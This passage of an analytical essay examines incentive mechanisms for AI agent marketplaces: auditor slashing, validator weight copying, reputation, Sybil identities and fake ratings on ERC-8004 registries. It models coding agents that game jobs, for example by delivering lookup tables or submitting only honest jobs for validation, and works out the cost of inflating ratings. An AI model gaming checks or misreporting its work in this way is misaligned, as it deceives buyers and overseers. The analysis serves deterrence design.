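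With a slashing coefficient of 2, an auditor that earns the full reward R for agreeing with the result loses 2R for disagreeing, so it has to agree two thirds of the time to break even. The researchers simulated auditors of varying accuracy over 600 rounds.

| Slash coefficient | Agreement needed to break even on full rewards | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | Auditors with 65% accuracy can still profit |
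| 2 | 67% | Auditors with 65–70% accuracy lose money |
| 4 | 80% | An auditor with 80% accuracy loses about 116 full rewards |

Shen and colleagues chose a coefficient of 2 and consider anything from 2 to 3 reasonable. They argue that a higher coefficient would drive honest auditors away from difficult cases. The simulation doesn't test this, because each auditor has the same accuracy in every round and can't turn down work.

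A larger slash could plausibly drive auditors away from hard skills. Suppose an auditor is right on 95% of easy skills and 75% of hard ones, and the final verdicts are correct. If the slash is twice the reference reward R, the auditor earns on average 0.85R on an easy skill and 0.25R on a hard one, before the cost of the review. If the slash is 4R, it still earns 0.75R on an easy skill but loses 0.25R on a hard one, so it leaves the hard skills to others. SIGIL raises the reward by a quarter of its original level for each interval in which too few auditors volunteer. But the slash is a multiple of the same reference reward, and if it rises too, hard skills stay unprofitable.

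New auditors have to agree with the result much more often than established ones to break even, because SIGIL scales rewards by reputation but charges everyone the full slash. A newcomer starts with a tenth of the maximum reputation, so at a slashing coefficient of 2 it has to agree about 95% of the time. The best single scanning tool in the researchers' tests was 96.0% accurate. Their main simulation, in which honest auditors prosper, pays everyone the full reward from the start.

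The paper reports that honest auditing is the only equilibrium in a single round. But the analysis covers one auditor's choice and assumes that the other 19 vote truthfully, without showing why they would. It also omits the cost of reviewing.

SIGIL has one source of truth besides the vote, which is re-auditing. If a re-audit shows that an approved skill was malicious, SIGIL slashes the auditors who approved it and gives 40% of that money to those who voted against it. Suppose five auditors have full reputations and four approve a malicious skill. If the fifth also approves, it earns R now and loses 2R if a re-audit exposes the skill. If it dissents, it loses 2R now and receives 3.2R if a re-audit exposes the skill. Leaving reputation aside, dissent pays better only if re-audits expose at least 58% of such mistakes.

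### Bittensor's validators

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own currency, has used payment for agreement on a large scale. It is divided into separate markets called subnets, where miners do the work and validators score it. Rao, Steeves and colleagues (2021), who introduced the network in *BitTensor*, acknowledge that nobody can audit the scores and expect most participants to choose scores that raise their own rank unless something stops them.

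Their answer was to pay more to participants trusted by the holders of most of the stake. They claim that this defeats any colluding group with less than half of the stake. In their calculation, the honest group starts with 51% and the colluders with 49%, and after 100 rounds the colluders' share has fallen to about 0.01%. But the two groups differ only in their stakes, so if the colluders started with 51%, the honest group would shrink to almost nothing instead.

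The later version works similarly. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and cuts any higher scores down to that level. Miners then earn in proportion to their combined scores. Validators earn more if they have more stake and if their scores stay close to the consensus. A validator can stay close to the consensus without examining any work by submitting scores that others have already published, which people in the network call weight copying.

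In the preprint *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) measured what the network rewarded in practice. They analysed daily records from all 64 active subnets between March 2023 and February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets. They calculated correlations within each subnet, on a scale where 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together exactly and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Role | Correlation of reward with stake | Correlation of reward with "performance" |
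|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that rewards follow stake far more closely than they follow quality. This is unsurprising for validators, who earn rewards in proportion to their stake under the network's rules. The figures for miners are harder to interpret. A miner's reward doesn't depend on its own stake in the formula that the preprint gives, so successful miners may just have kept their earnings in the network as stake.

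"Performance" also measures quality only indirectly. For a miner, it is a trust score that comes from the validators, and for a validator, it is how closely its scores match the median. Lui and Sun suggest paying validators more for performance to discourage weight copying, but that could easily encourage it, because a validator that copies everyone else would do very well on this measure.

They also found that the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake in the median subnet, and that fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority in more than half of the subnets. The protection against collusion therefore depended on the honesty of a few owners.

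Lui and Sun's data stop on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed its rules, so their figures describe only the earlier system. Under that system, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new currency among the subnets. The change, called Dynamic TAO, replaced the validators' decisions with a valuation based on where all participants place their stakes. Lui and Sun expect it to alter the concentration of power considerably. As they describe it, the change affects how currency is divided among subnets, but not the rule that pays validators for agreeing with one another.

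### Occasional checks against the truth

Shelby deals with lazy auditors by checking a small random sample of their reports. When a storage provider passes an audit, it sends the auditor a short cryptographic proof that it holds the data, which the auditor keeps. The blockchain later picks a few of the reported passes, and the auditor must submit the proofs for them. The blockchain can verify these proofs with certainty, and an auditor who can't produce a valid one loses part of its stake.

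Crystal and colleagues prove that honest storage and honest auditing are then an equilibrium if storage and auditing both pay more than they cost and the slash T is large enough. Let r be the reward for a reported pass, c the cost of an audit, π the chance that the blockchain inspects a reported pass, and ε the chance that an honest provider accidentally sends a faulty proof. The slash must satisfy

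T ≥ r(1 − π)/π + c/(επ).

The first term stops auditors from reporting a pass when they have no valid proof, and the second makes it worth checking whether the proof is valid. An auditor who doesn't check saves c and gets caught only if the proof is faulty and the blockchain inspects that report. As faults become rarer, the required slash grows without limit, so the verifier's dilemma remains.

Shelby can tolerate this because its audits cost very little. Its engineers estimate that an audit costs about $0.0000001 and earns five times as much, that the blockchain inspects about one reported pass in 5,000, and that the slash is at least $1,000. Under the formula, that slash is large enough if at least one proof in two million is faulty.

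An honest auditor that did its work also loses $1,000 if its equipment fails and it can't produce the proof in time. If this happened in more than one inspection in 500,000, the losses would wipe out the profit from auditing. The slashing condition doesn't account for this risk.

The preprint also claims that honesty is the only equilibrium, but this requires a penalty that is missing from its stated conditions. Suppose nobody stores anything, nobody audits, and everyone reports that everyone else failed. A provider who started storing data would gain nothing, because the others would still report a failure. Another part of the protocol breaks this pattern by checking providers with low scores directly on the blockchain and slashing those who have lost the data.

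Colluding providers gain little in Shelby while they make up less than half of all providers. Outsiders still form the majority that judges each provider, so the colluders have to store their data and can save only the cost of auditing one another. For 40 colluders, that is at most about $0.00016 per round of audits. They save it by skipping those audits and giving one another proofs only if the blockchain requires them. To prevent this, Crystal and colleagues propose requiring auditors to publish with their reports a fixed digital fingerprint of the proofs they have received, so that they can't collect the proofs later.

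These results assume that each provider is a separate party, and they cover only one round. The researchers have ties to the project. Goren works on Shelby at Aptos Labs, and Kominers is a research partner at a16z crypto, which has invested in Aptos.

No cryptographic proof can show that a program is well written, so a coding market can't copy Shelby directly. It can instead plant jobs that it has gamed itself, so that it knows the correct verdict in advance. Huang and colleagues suggest this for TRUST, with planted errors that range from obvious arithmetic contradictions to mistakes only a specialist would notice. They would also look for auditors whose approval rate stays the same as the segments get harder.

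Planting jobs with known faults ensures that auditors still receive some faulty work when real gaming disappears. If 2% of an auditor's jobs are plants and a careful review costs 1, a slash of 50 for approving a plant makes the review worthwhile, but only if careful auditors recognise every plant. If they recognise only half, the slash has to be 100. A careful auditor then loses an average of 1 per job for missed plants, which leaves no profit from a fee of 2 after paying for the review.

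The market also has to plant some jobs that it knows to be honest, or auditors could avoid having their stakes slashed by rejecting everything. The planted jobs have to resemble real work, because auditors who can recognise them by their style or by the account that submitted them can review only those and approve everything else unread.

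## Reputation as something to lose

An agent caught gaming loses its fee and its stake, and if buyers stop hiring it, it also loses the profit it would have earned on later jobs. This lost profit, L, is the deterrent value of reputation. Shi and colleagues included a loss of this kind in their formula for stakes but took its size as given. L depends on how profitable honest work is, how many jobs the agent still expects to do, and how soon it can come back after being caught.

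Unlike a stake, an operator doesn't have to post a reputation in advance, so it ties up no capital, and an operator with no savings can still have one. But the market can only destroy a reputation, not confiscate it, so a buyer who paid for a lookup table gets no compensation. A reputation is also worth nothing to an agent that is about to leave, whereas a stake deters as well on the last job as on the first.

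Suppose the coding agent does one job per period for a profit of 4, and values money received next period at 95% of the same sum today. This discount factor covers interest and the chance that its business will end for some unrelated reason. If buyers never hire it again after it is caught, it loses

L = 4 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 76.

Honest work earns 4 now and preserves the 76. Gaming earns 10 and preserves the 76 if nobody notices, but otherwise the agent loses its stake and its future profit. Honest work therefore pays at least as well when

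p(w + S + L) ≥ c.

With p at 0.1 and no stake, the left-hand side is 8.6, which is above the cost of 6. Permanent exclusion can therefore replace the whole stake of 50 that the agent needed when it had no future to lose.

False positives do more damage here, because they also reduce the future profit that keeps agents honest. If 2% of honest jobs lead to permanent exclusion, an honest agent lasts 50 jobs on average, and L falls from 76 to about 52. Its pay and future profit then total 62, but the gap between p and q narrows to 0.08, so deterrence requires 75. To cover the shortfall of 13, the market would need a stake of about 17.5, because the risk of losing the stake by mistake lowers L a little further.

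### Why honest work has to pay a premium

An agent loses nothing by being excluded if honest work only covers its costs. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, made this the basis of a theory of prices. In their model, no court will enforce a firm's promises, and buyers discover quality only after paying. Buyers share what they learn, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all its customers in the next period. Even so, firms always cheat at the ordinary competitive price, because it leaves them no profit to lose. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality, the only quality they can check in advance.

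A higher price can solve the problem. Suppose the coding agent keeps its fee even when caught, and every buyer hears about a gamed job one period later. Gaming then gives the agent a one-time gain of 6. A profit of 0.32 on every later job is worth about 6 today, so a fee of 6.32 is just enough to keep it honest. The extra 0.32 is the interest the agent could have earned on the 6 it gave up. Klein and Leffler compare this extra amount to "protection money" that buyers pay for good quality. They find the idea in Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals.

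The premium has to be much larger when most gaming goes unnoticed. If the market catches one gamed job in ten and withholds the fee, as in the earlier examples, the agent needs a profit of 2.70 per job to stay honest without a stake, so the fee must be at least 8.70.

Such profits should attract competitors, but in Klein and Leffler's account competitors can't drive the price down, because buyers know what good work costs and treat any lower price as a sign that the seller will cheat. Firms instead compete by spending money on things they could not resell, such as advertising or an expensive sign, until the extra profit only repays the spending. A firm that cheats loses the future sales that would have repaid this spending, so the spending works like collateral.

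Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) describes a different investment, in which new sellers offer good work below cost until buyers know them, then recover the loss through later premiums. At a fee of 8.70, the coding agent's premiums from the next period onwards are worth about 51 today, so a newcomer could afford to lose up to that much on its first job to become an established seller.

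This mechanism depends on buyers turning down prices that are too low. Many buyers in an agent market don't know what a job costs to do well, and a purchasing program that always chose the cheapest agent with an adequate rating would push fees towards 6. Its owner would save money on each job, but the agents would lose their reason to do the job properly.

Price premiums also fail to deter cheating if everyone knows when a seller will close. Buyers expect the seller to cheat in the final period and won't pay for quality then. The seller therefore has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that a premium can still work if buyers know the business will end but not when.

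### Starting again under a new name

Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating could not return to the same industry under another name, but an agent's operator often can. If the coding agent's new account regains full trade after five periods, L is only the profit from those five periods, about 17.2, and the required stake is about 33. If the account recovers after one period, L is 3.8 and the required stake rises to about 46. Without a stake, the agent would have to stay out of business for at least 21 periods for the lost profit to deter cheating.

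The table combines this with the effect of the fee, keeping p at 0.1 and the cost of honest work at 6.

| Fee | Honest profit per job | Stake if a caught agent never returns | Stake if it recovers after five periods | Stake if it recovers after one period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 33 | 46 |
| 8.70 | 2.70 | 0 | 40 | 49 |
| 8 | 2 | 14 | 43 | 50 |
| 7 | 1 | 34 | 49 | 52 |
| 6 | 0 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

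An agent that can return under a new identity after one period needs about as large a stake at a fee of 8 as an agent with no reputation needs at a fee of 10. Higher fees help little when agents can replace their identities this easily.

Buyers can make a new identity less attractive by treating all newcomers badly. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much harm this does and whether anything less harmful would work. They studied a large group whose members meet in random pairs each period. Each member of a pair gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the partner gets −1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but members can change names for free. After each period, newcomers replace a fixed share of the members.

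If names were permanent, members could cooperate with everyone except recent cheats, and nobody would gain by cheating. If members can change names freely, a cheat can return as an apparent newcomer. The group could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but people occasionally make mistakes, such as hitting the wrong key, and in a large group someone's mistake would soon end all cooperation.

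Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established members, who cheat them some of the time. If a tenth of the members leave each period and mistakes are very rare, established members have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A newcomer's average payoff in its first period is then about −0.05, while an established member's is about 1.06. An established member gains 1 by cheating a partner, but it has a 90% chance of still being there next period, when it would return as a newcomer and be 1.11 worse off. The expected loss is therefore about 1, which cancels the gain from cheating.

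The group gets about 5% less than it would from full cooperation. Each member gives up about half a unit over its lifetime, because it loses more as a newcomer than it later takes from other newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does appreciably better when the group is large, mistakes are rare and fewer than 30% of members leave each period. Established members must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and change names. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to established members. Restricting newcomers to small, low-risk dealings is less efficient, because nobody receives the value they forgo.

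Honest newcomers therefore bear an entry cost too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. In the coding market, if new names were free and there were no stakes, entry would have to cost 50 to deter gaming at p = 0.1. An honest operator planning only ten jobs would expect to earn 40, so it would stay away. The entry cost is less wasteful when newcomers discount their early work than when they sit idle waiting for their first jobs, because the discounts at least benefit buyers.

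A stake of 50 can have the same effect at a lower cost because an honest agent gets it back. If capital costs 1% per job, the stake costs 0.5 per job. Friedman and Resnick mention such bonds but prefer entry fees, since bonds need an authority to decide who has misbehaved. An agent market that audits work already has such an authority, so the main obstacle is finding the capital.

When some people are much richer than others, an entry fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating can keep the poor from joining. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a given sum matters a hundred times as much to a poor member as to a rich one. To outweigh a rich member's gain of 1 from cheating, the fee must be worth more than 1 to that member, which makes it worth more than 100 to a poor one. A poor member can expect only about 10 from a lifetime of full cooperation, so would not join. Sharing the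 fees among existing members would compensate those who stay long enough, but it would also encourage people to stay just to collect the payments.

They propose instead that a trusted intermediary issue each person one pseudonym per community and never replace it. Anyone could still use an ordinary account, but others would distrust it. The intermediary can check that a person hasn't asked before, then certify the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called blind signing. This restores almost full cooperation without revealing who anyone is. In an agent market, the intermediary would have to issue pseudonyms to operators, because an operator can make any number of copies of its software.

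### When a good record is worth stealing from

An agent with a better record has more future business to lose, but clients also trust it with more money. Gatta and colleagues built their model around this conflict. Each rating has a level, F, and a maturity, M, which both range from 0 to 1. Together they determine v, the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent in a period. In the paper's numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a perfect rating level but a quarter of full maturity handles half the maximum value.

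In each period the agent either continues in business or steals. If it continues, it earns a fee f per unit of volume, pays for the capital tied up in its stake, and chooses the quality of its work. Better quality costs more now and raises the rating later. When capital costs a per unit of stake, its profit for the period is

f × v − a × κₛ × v − the cost of quality,

where κₛ is the stake as a share of the volume handled. If it steals, it takes a share θ of the volume, loses its stake and pays a fixed cost κᵣ to resume business. It gains

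(θ − κₛ)v − κᵣ

and restarts with a poor reputation.

The comparison for a single period gives what Gatta and colleagues call the myopic staking threshold,

(θ − f − κᵣ/v_max) / (1 − a),

where v_max is the volume at a perfect, fully mature rating. Below this threshold, an agent with a good enough reputation gains more in the current period by stealing than by working, even if quality costs nothing. In their main numerical example, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06, κᵣ is 0.05 and the maximum volume is 1. If a is 0.03, the threshold is a stake of about 61% of the money handled, which would make honest business very expensive.

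Future fees can greatly reduce this figure. Gatta and colleagues derive exact results for the limit in which reputation barely changes from one period to the next, so a thief that restarts with a small business stays small. With a discount factor of 0.95, a unit of volume that the agent handles honestly forever is worth 0.06/0.05 = 1.2, while stealing it brings 0.7. The agent therefore never steals, and the advantage of honesty over stealing grows with its reputation.

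If the discount factor β is 0.9, honest fees are worth only 0.6 per unit, less than the 0.7 from theft, so a better reputation makes stealing more attractive. An agent without a stake stays honest while its volume is small, because restarting would cost more than it could steal. Once its volume passes about 45% of the maximum, it gains more by stealing. Without stakes, in this limit, temptation rises with reputation whenever the gain from theft per unit, θ, exceeds the value of honest fees per unit, f/(1 − β).

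A fairly small stake can reverse this. With the same numbers and a equal to 0.03, the formula implies that a stake of about 8% of volume deters even an agent with a perfect record, because the agent would also lose its expected future fees. Without those fees to lose, the stake would have to be 61%. However, the model assumes that a thief always loses its stake and reputation, whereas the coding agent had a chance of escaping detection. A market that catches only some thieves would need larger stakes.

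Expensive capital can make a stake a weaker deterrent. An honest agent pays a per unit of stake every period, for a total of a/(1 − β), while a thief loses the unit once. If β is 0.95 and a is 0.075, holding the stake forever costs 1.5 per unit, more than losing it. A larger stake can then make theft relatively more tempting to agents with large volumes. Gatta and colleagues show that in the same limit, a larger stake never makes an honest agent steal as long as a is smaller than f. They leave open what happens when the stake costs more than the fees.

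They also solved the full problem numerically on a grid of 300 rating levels by 300 maturity levels. Theft was generally worthwhile at fewer combinations of rating and maturity when stakes were larger or agents were more patient. The exact formula for the boundary between honesty and theft was nearly accurate when reputation moved a thousandth of the way towards its new value each period. As that share rose towards a fifth, the formula became less accurate and temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation.

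Whether theft is worthwhile also depends on what happens to the thief's record. In one version of the model, the thief has to start again under a new identity, with rating and maturity both at 1% of the maximum. In another, it keeps its old identity and all its maturity, but its rating falls. Theft was generally worthwhile at fewer combinations when the thief had to start again. That isn't a reason to welcome name changes, because a thief that can choose will take whichever identity is worth more. The market therefore has to make sure that neither identity preserves much of the thief's old business.

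The model is less informative about gaming. It counts an agent as honest if the agent doesn't steal, even if it delivers the lowest possible quality. An agent's rating always improves with the true quality of its work, so it can't earn a good rating with a lookup table. Gatta and colleagues find that, for agents that never steal, the optimal quality falls as the rating rises, because further improvements bring less extra business. It rises with maturity, because a good rating attracts more business when more evidence supports it. Larger stakes reduce quality by making extra business less profitable, which is a reason to require stakes no larger than necessary for deterrence.

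### Reputations that fade

Ratings in Gatta and colleagues' model follow quality exactly, whereas real buyers sometimes complain about good work and praise bad work. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson examined the long-run effect of such errors in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004). In their theory, a seller's reputation is the belief others hold about whether the seller is always honest or is an opportunist who behaves honestly only when it pays. An opportunist can profit for a while from being mistaken for an always-honest seller.

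Suppose honest jobs get a bad review 5% of the time and gamed jobs 20% of the time. Buyers are 99% sure that the coding agent is honest, and they expect an opportunist in its position to game. One bad review lowers their belief to about 96%, which will hardly affect the agent's business, so an opportunist has little reason to avoid gaming the next job. But the reviews add up. If it keeps gaming, its expected record after about 33 jobs would make buyers think it equally likely to be honest or an opportunist.

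Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that, under fairly general conditions, an opportunist can't keep up this kind of reputation forever. If it always behaved like the honest type, buyers would attribute every bad review to chance, and it would then have no reason to stay honest. If it sometimes cheats, buyers eventually learn from its reviews that it isn't the honest type. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and a seller might earn a great deal before its reputation fades.

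The result leaves the deterrence condition for the coding agent intact, because that condition relies on a rule that a caught agent loses future business, and buyers can apply the rule even if they know the agent is an opportunist. But the result suggests that without such a rule, a long record of good reviews cannot be relied on to deter gaming.

A simple lifetime average of reviews can add to the problem because it protects established agents, who have the most business to lose, from almost any consequence of a single bad job. A one-star review lowers an agent's average to about 4.64 after ten five-star reviews, but only to 4.996 after 1,000. Giving more weight to recent reviews would make each job matter more, though honest agents would also lose more from an unfair review. A confirmed audit finding needs its own penalty, or it will affect the average no more than any other complaint.

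### Lower stakes for trusted agents

Since L can replace part of the stake, a market could require less capital as an agent's reputation grows. At p = 0.1 and a fee of 10, the coding agent would post a stake of 50 with no reputation, 33 once it had 17.2 of future profit at risk, and nothing once it had at least 50 at risk. New operators would still need the full amount, but honest ones could recover most of it as they became established.

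In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, a preprint on networks without a central operator, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum stake that falls as an agent's reputation rises. They note that an attacker might build up a good record to attack with a small stake. To guard against this, they require that the part of the minimum stake the network can slash always be at least as large as the most the agent could gain from a single attack.

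This safeguard is weaker than it appears because it ignores the probability of detection, p. The coding agent gains 6 by gaming one job, so a stake of 6 would satisfy the safeguard. But if the agent is about to leave and p is 0.1, it expects to lose only 0.1 × (10 + 6) = 1.6 by gaming, far less than the 6 it saves. To deter an agent on its last job, the market needs a stake of 50, the same stake it requires from a newcomer. A smaller stake works only if the agent plans to stay, which a market usually can't check. With a stake of 6, the agent must also have at least 44 in future profit that it would lose if caught.

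The rule lowers the stake as an agent's reputation grows, whereas Gatta and colleagues' stake rises with reputation because it is a fixed share of the business handled. They differ because the gain from theft grows with the agent's record, while the gain from gaming a fixed-price job does not, so future profit can gradually replace the stake for such jobs. A market where agents both do jobs and hold money could therefore lower the stake for jobs while keeping a separate one for the money held.

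A good reputation in one kind of work can also be misleading in another. Zhang and colleagues did not test their stake rule, but they simulated a related reputation system with 100 participants and five types of work. Attackers earned good records in code generation, partly through collusive feedback, and then delivered bad work as security reviewers. When clients relied on a single overall reputation score, the attack success rate was 37.6%, compared with 21.8% when they chose providers at random. The proposed system, which kept separate but linked scores and slashed stakes on verified evidence of fraud, cut the rate to 2.9%. Without slashing, the rate was 33.3%, so most of the improvement came from slashing.

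The system detected about 95% of attackers once it had verified evidence, but its false-positive rate was about 55%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the settings are not ready for use and suggest adjusting the threshold and allowing appeals. If the same rates applied to each of the coding agent's jobs, and the agent lost its pay and stake whenever it was flagged, a stake large enough to deter gaming would make honest work lose money at any fee below 14.2.

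## Fake identities and manufactured ratings

A rating is also a proxy score, and an agent can raise it by writing fake reviews instead of doing better work. This weakens reputation as a deterrent, because an agent never loses more from a bad record than it would cost to repair it. At a detection probability of 0.1, the coding agent stays honest without a stake only if getting caught costs it at least 50 in future profit. Suppose buyers learn of a gamed job only through the agent's average rating, and the agent can restore that average with 100 fake ratings at 0.01 each. Getting caught then costs the agent 1 instead of 50, so the market must require a stake of 49, compared with 50 if agents had no reputation.

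Fake ratings usually come from fake accounts, known as Sybil identities after John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur argued that a network with no central authority to vouch for identities can't rule out such accounts under realistic conditions. If the network made every account solve a hard puzzle, for example, someone with a hundred times the usual computing power could still pass as a hundred people.

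An operator can escape a bad record by opening a new seller account, which makes exclusion a weaker threat. It can also use fake buyer accounts to inflate its own rating or damage a rival's. An entry fee for sellers makes it expensive to abandon a record but does nothing about fake buyers. False complaints also weaken deterrence because they raise the false-positive rate, q.

### What ERC-8004 establishes

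*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries to help agents from different organisations find and assess one another when they have no existing trust.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent's services. The registry shows which account controls the number, but not who is behind the account. A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warns that the registry can't guarantee that the advertised services work or are harmless. The number is also a token that its owner can sell, and the buyer gets the feedback attached to it.

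The reputation registry lets accounts post numerical feedback about an agent, with labels for what the number measures. It shows only that a particular account posted that number. The current version blocks ratings from the agent's owner and authorised operators, but they can rate the agent from a new account. Reviewers don't have to show that they bought anything.

Both drafts were stricter and required the agent to authorise each client before that client could leave feedback. This would have made it harder for strangers to damage a rival's record. It would not have stopped an agent from authorising its own fake clients, as the later draft acknowledges, and it might have let agents shut out critics.

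The validation registry would record independent checks of an agent's work. In the later draft, the agent picks both the validator and which jobs to submit for checking. A coding agent could therefore game nine jobs out of ten, submit only the one it did honestly and earn a perfect validation record. The draft leaves it to the checking services to set validators' incentives.

### Three blockchains in early 2026

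In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how people use these registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains. Their preprint covers every registration and feedback record from the launch on 29 January 2026 to 13 May, with 173,473 agents and 155,300 feedback records. They also downloaded the files the records pointed to and collected data on payments and transaction fees.

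| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of posting a record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
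| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The study omits the validation registry because nobody had deployed it on these blockchains. A version of the preprint revised in late September 2026 or later still calls its deployment "pending", though that wording may be older than the revision. In July, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) announced that the standard's official list of contracts now included its network. The announcement listed identity and reputation registries but no validation registry. Neither source rules out a later deployment on the three blockchains.

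The abstract describes the 3%, 4% and 15% as agents with a "live" service endpoint, an address where clients can reach the service. The measurement checked only whether a valid registration file lists such a service, so the share that would answer a request may be lower. More than half of the Ethereum agents had no file. Some empty registrations may be harmless, because platforms register identities in bulk and pass them on to users. *AgentValve* cites more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026, but that count is a poor guide to the number of working agents.

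Even genuine ratings are hard to interpret. The standard sets no scale, and the registry's built-in summary is a plain average. Reviewers have used the same field for marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, some records labelled "review" appear to be marks out of five and others marks out of 100, so a perfect 5 out of five can look like a very low mark out of 100.

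The registry accepts almost any number, so a single record can also move an average as far as an attacker likes. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one more record of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to 100 would rule out this trick, but manipulation would still be cheap. To raise an average m, based on n ratings, to a target τ, an attacker needs

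k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

extra ratings of 100, rounded up. If the coding agent has 100 honest ratings that average 80, it needs 100 fake ones to reach 90, which would cost about 27 cents on Base. Most agents have far fewer ratings than that. For feedback that appears to use a 100-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needs just one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

Xiong and colleagues found that the median Base agent with at least one traceable payment had received $0.70 in total, about 259 times the cost of a feedback record. The data understate some agents' revenue because the researchers dropped payments they couldn't assign to one agent. These figures don't show how profitable a fake rating is, because that depends on how many buyers consult the ratings, which the study doesn't measure.

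### How reliable are the Sybil flags?

New blockchain accounts usually need currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to fund them. Xiong and colleagues found the account that first sent money to each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source, even when the trail crossed blockchains.

This method could flag unrelated people. Customers who withdraw from the same currency exchange may share a first funder, and so may users of a platform that gives new accounts a small starting balance. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts, but they don't mention excluding exchanges' ordinary accounts, and they report no error rate. Testing the method on a random sample of accounts that had never posted feedback would give some idea of how often unrelated users share a first funder.

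The behavior of some flagged groups is much stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who were clearly not independent customers. They posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all feedback there. 73% of their ratings were a score of 70, and they posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours.

However, they may not have been trying to promote anyone. Among agents on BNB Smart Chain that also had unflagged feedback, removing the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points, so the flagged ratings had mostly lowered scores. On Ethereum, removing them lowered the median score by 11 points, which fits self-promotion better. On Base, it made almost no difference. Automated monitoring or careless testing could explain some of this activity, but ratings produced that way would still be useless as customer reviews.

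Payment records raise further doubts about the flags. On Base, 92.6% of feedback that claimed a proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for feedback without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that claiming a proof means little, since reviewers can enter anything they like. But 669 of the 770 claimed proofs contained payment codes that led to real payments. Either operators were paying their own agents in order to review them, or the method flagged many real customers.

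The method also misses some Sybils, because an operator can fund each account separately or route the money through a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the accounts then became inactive. Since the main method ignored funding from contracts, it could have caught these accounts only through some other link.

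The flagged shares are therefore rough estimates of how much feedback lacks an independent source, not of how much is fraudulent. Even if many of the flags are wrong, 98.7% to 100% of feedback records, depending on the blockchain, included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use, though some may have paid by other means or from another account.

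### Making false ratings more expensive

The simplest remedy is a better average, such as the median, which a single extreme rating barely affects. The median doesn't move far until there are as many fake ratings as honest ones. If all 100 of the coding agent's honest ratings are 80, 99 fake ratings of 100 leave the median at 80, but 101 raise it to 100. Posting those 101 ratings on Base would still cost less than 30 cents. And if over 90% of feedback there is fake, the median mostly reflects the fake ratings. Limiting each reviewer's influence prevents one account from rating the same agent 1,181 times, as one did on Base, but the operator can spread the ratings over more accounts.

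Xiong and colleagues also recommend tying each rating to a payment that anyone can verify. This works better against ratings meant to damage a competitor's score than against ratings meant to inflate one's own. A rival that wants to lower the coding agent's average from 80 to 70 needs 15 ratings of zero, which now cost about four cents on Base. If every rating required a purchase at the usual price of 10, the rival would have to spend 150, most of which would go to the coding agent.

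An agent that buys from itself gets its money back, apart from fees. If the market keeps 5% of each payment, a fake job priced at 10 costs the agent 0.5. The 100 fake ratings that raise its average to 90 then cost 50. The agent could avoid most of this cost by selling itself jobs for a cent each, so a rating's weight has to depend on how much the reviewer paid.

In the study's data, 668 of the 669 payments behind feedback on Base went to a single escrow contract that many sellers share. The deposit doesn't identify the seller, and the escrow later pays an account that doesn't have to appear in the agent's registration. A registry would need a reliable link between the job, the payment and the agent before it could reject false proofs.

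If an account's weight in the score is proportional to its spending, opening more accounts brings no advantage. A hundred accounts that spend 1 each have the same influence as one account that spends 100. But large customers then dominate the score. A market could reduce their influence by using the square root of each account's spending, but the single account would then have a weight of 10 and the hundred accounts a combined weight of 100. Xiong and colleagues recommend weighting scores by the number of distinct reviewers with evidence of a purchase, which would also reward splitting purchases across accounts unless the market could tell that one person was behind them.

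Another option is a deposit that reviewers lose if a rating proves false. The market would then need to audit reviews as well as work to identify false ratings. Honest customers might also stop leaving criticism they couldn't prove.

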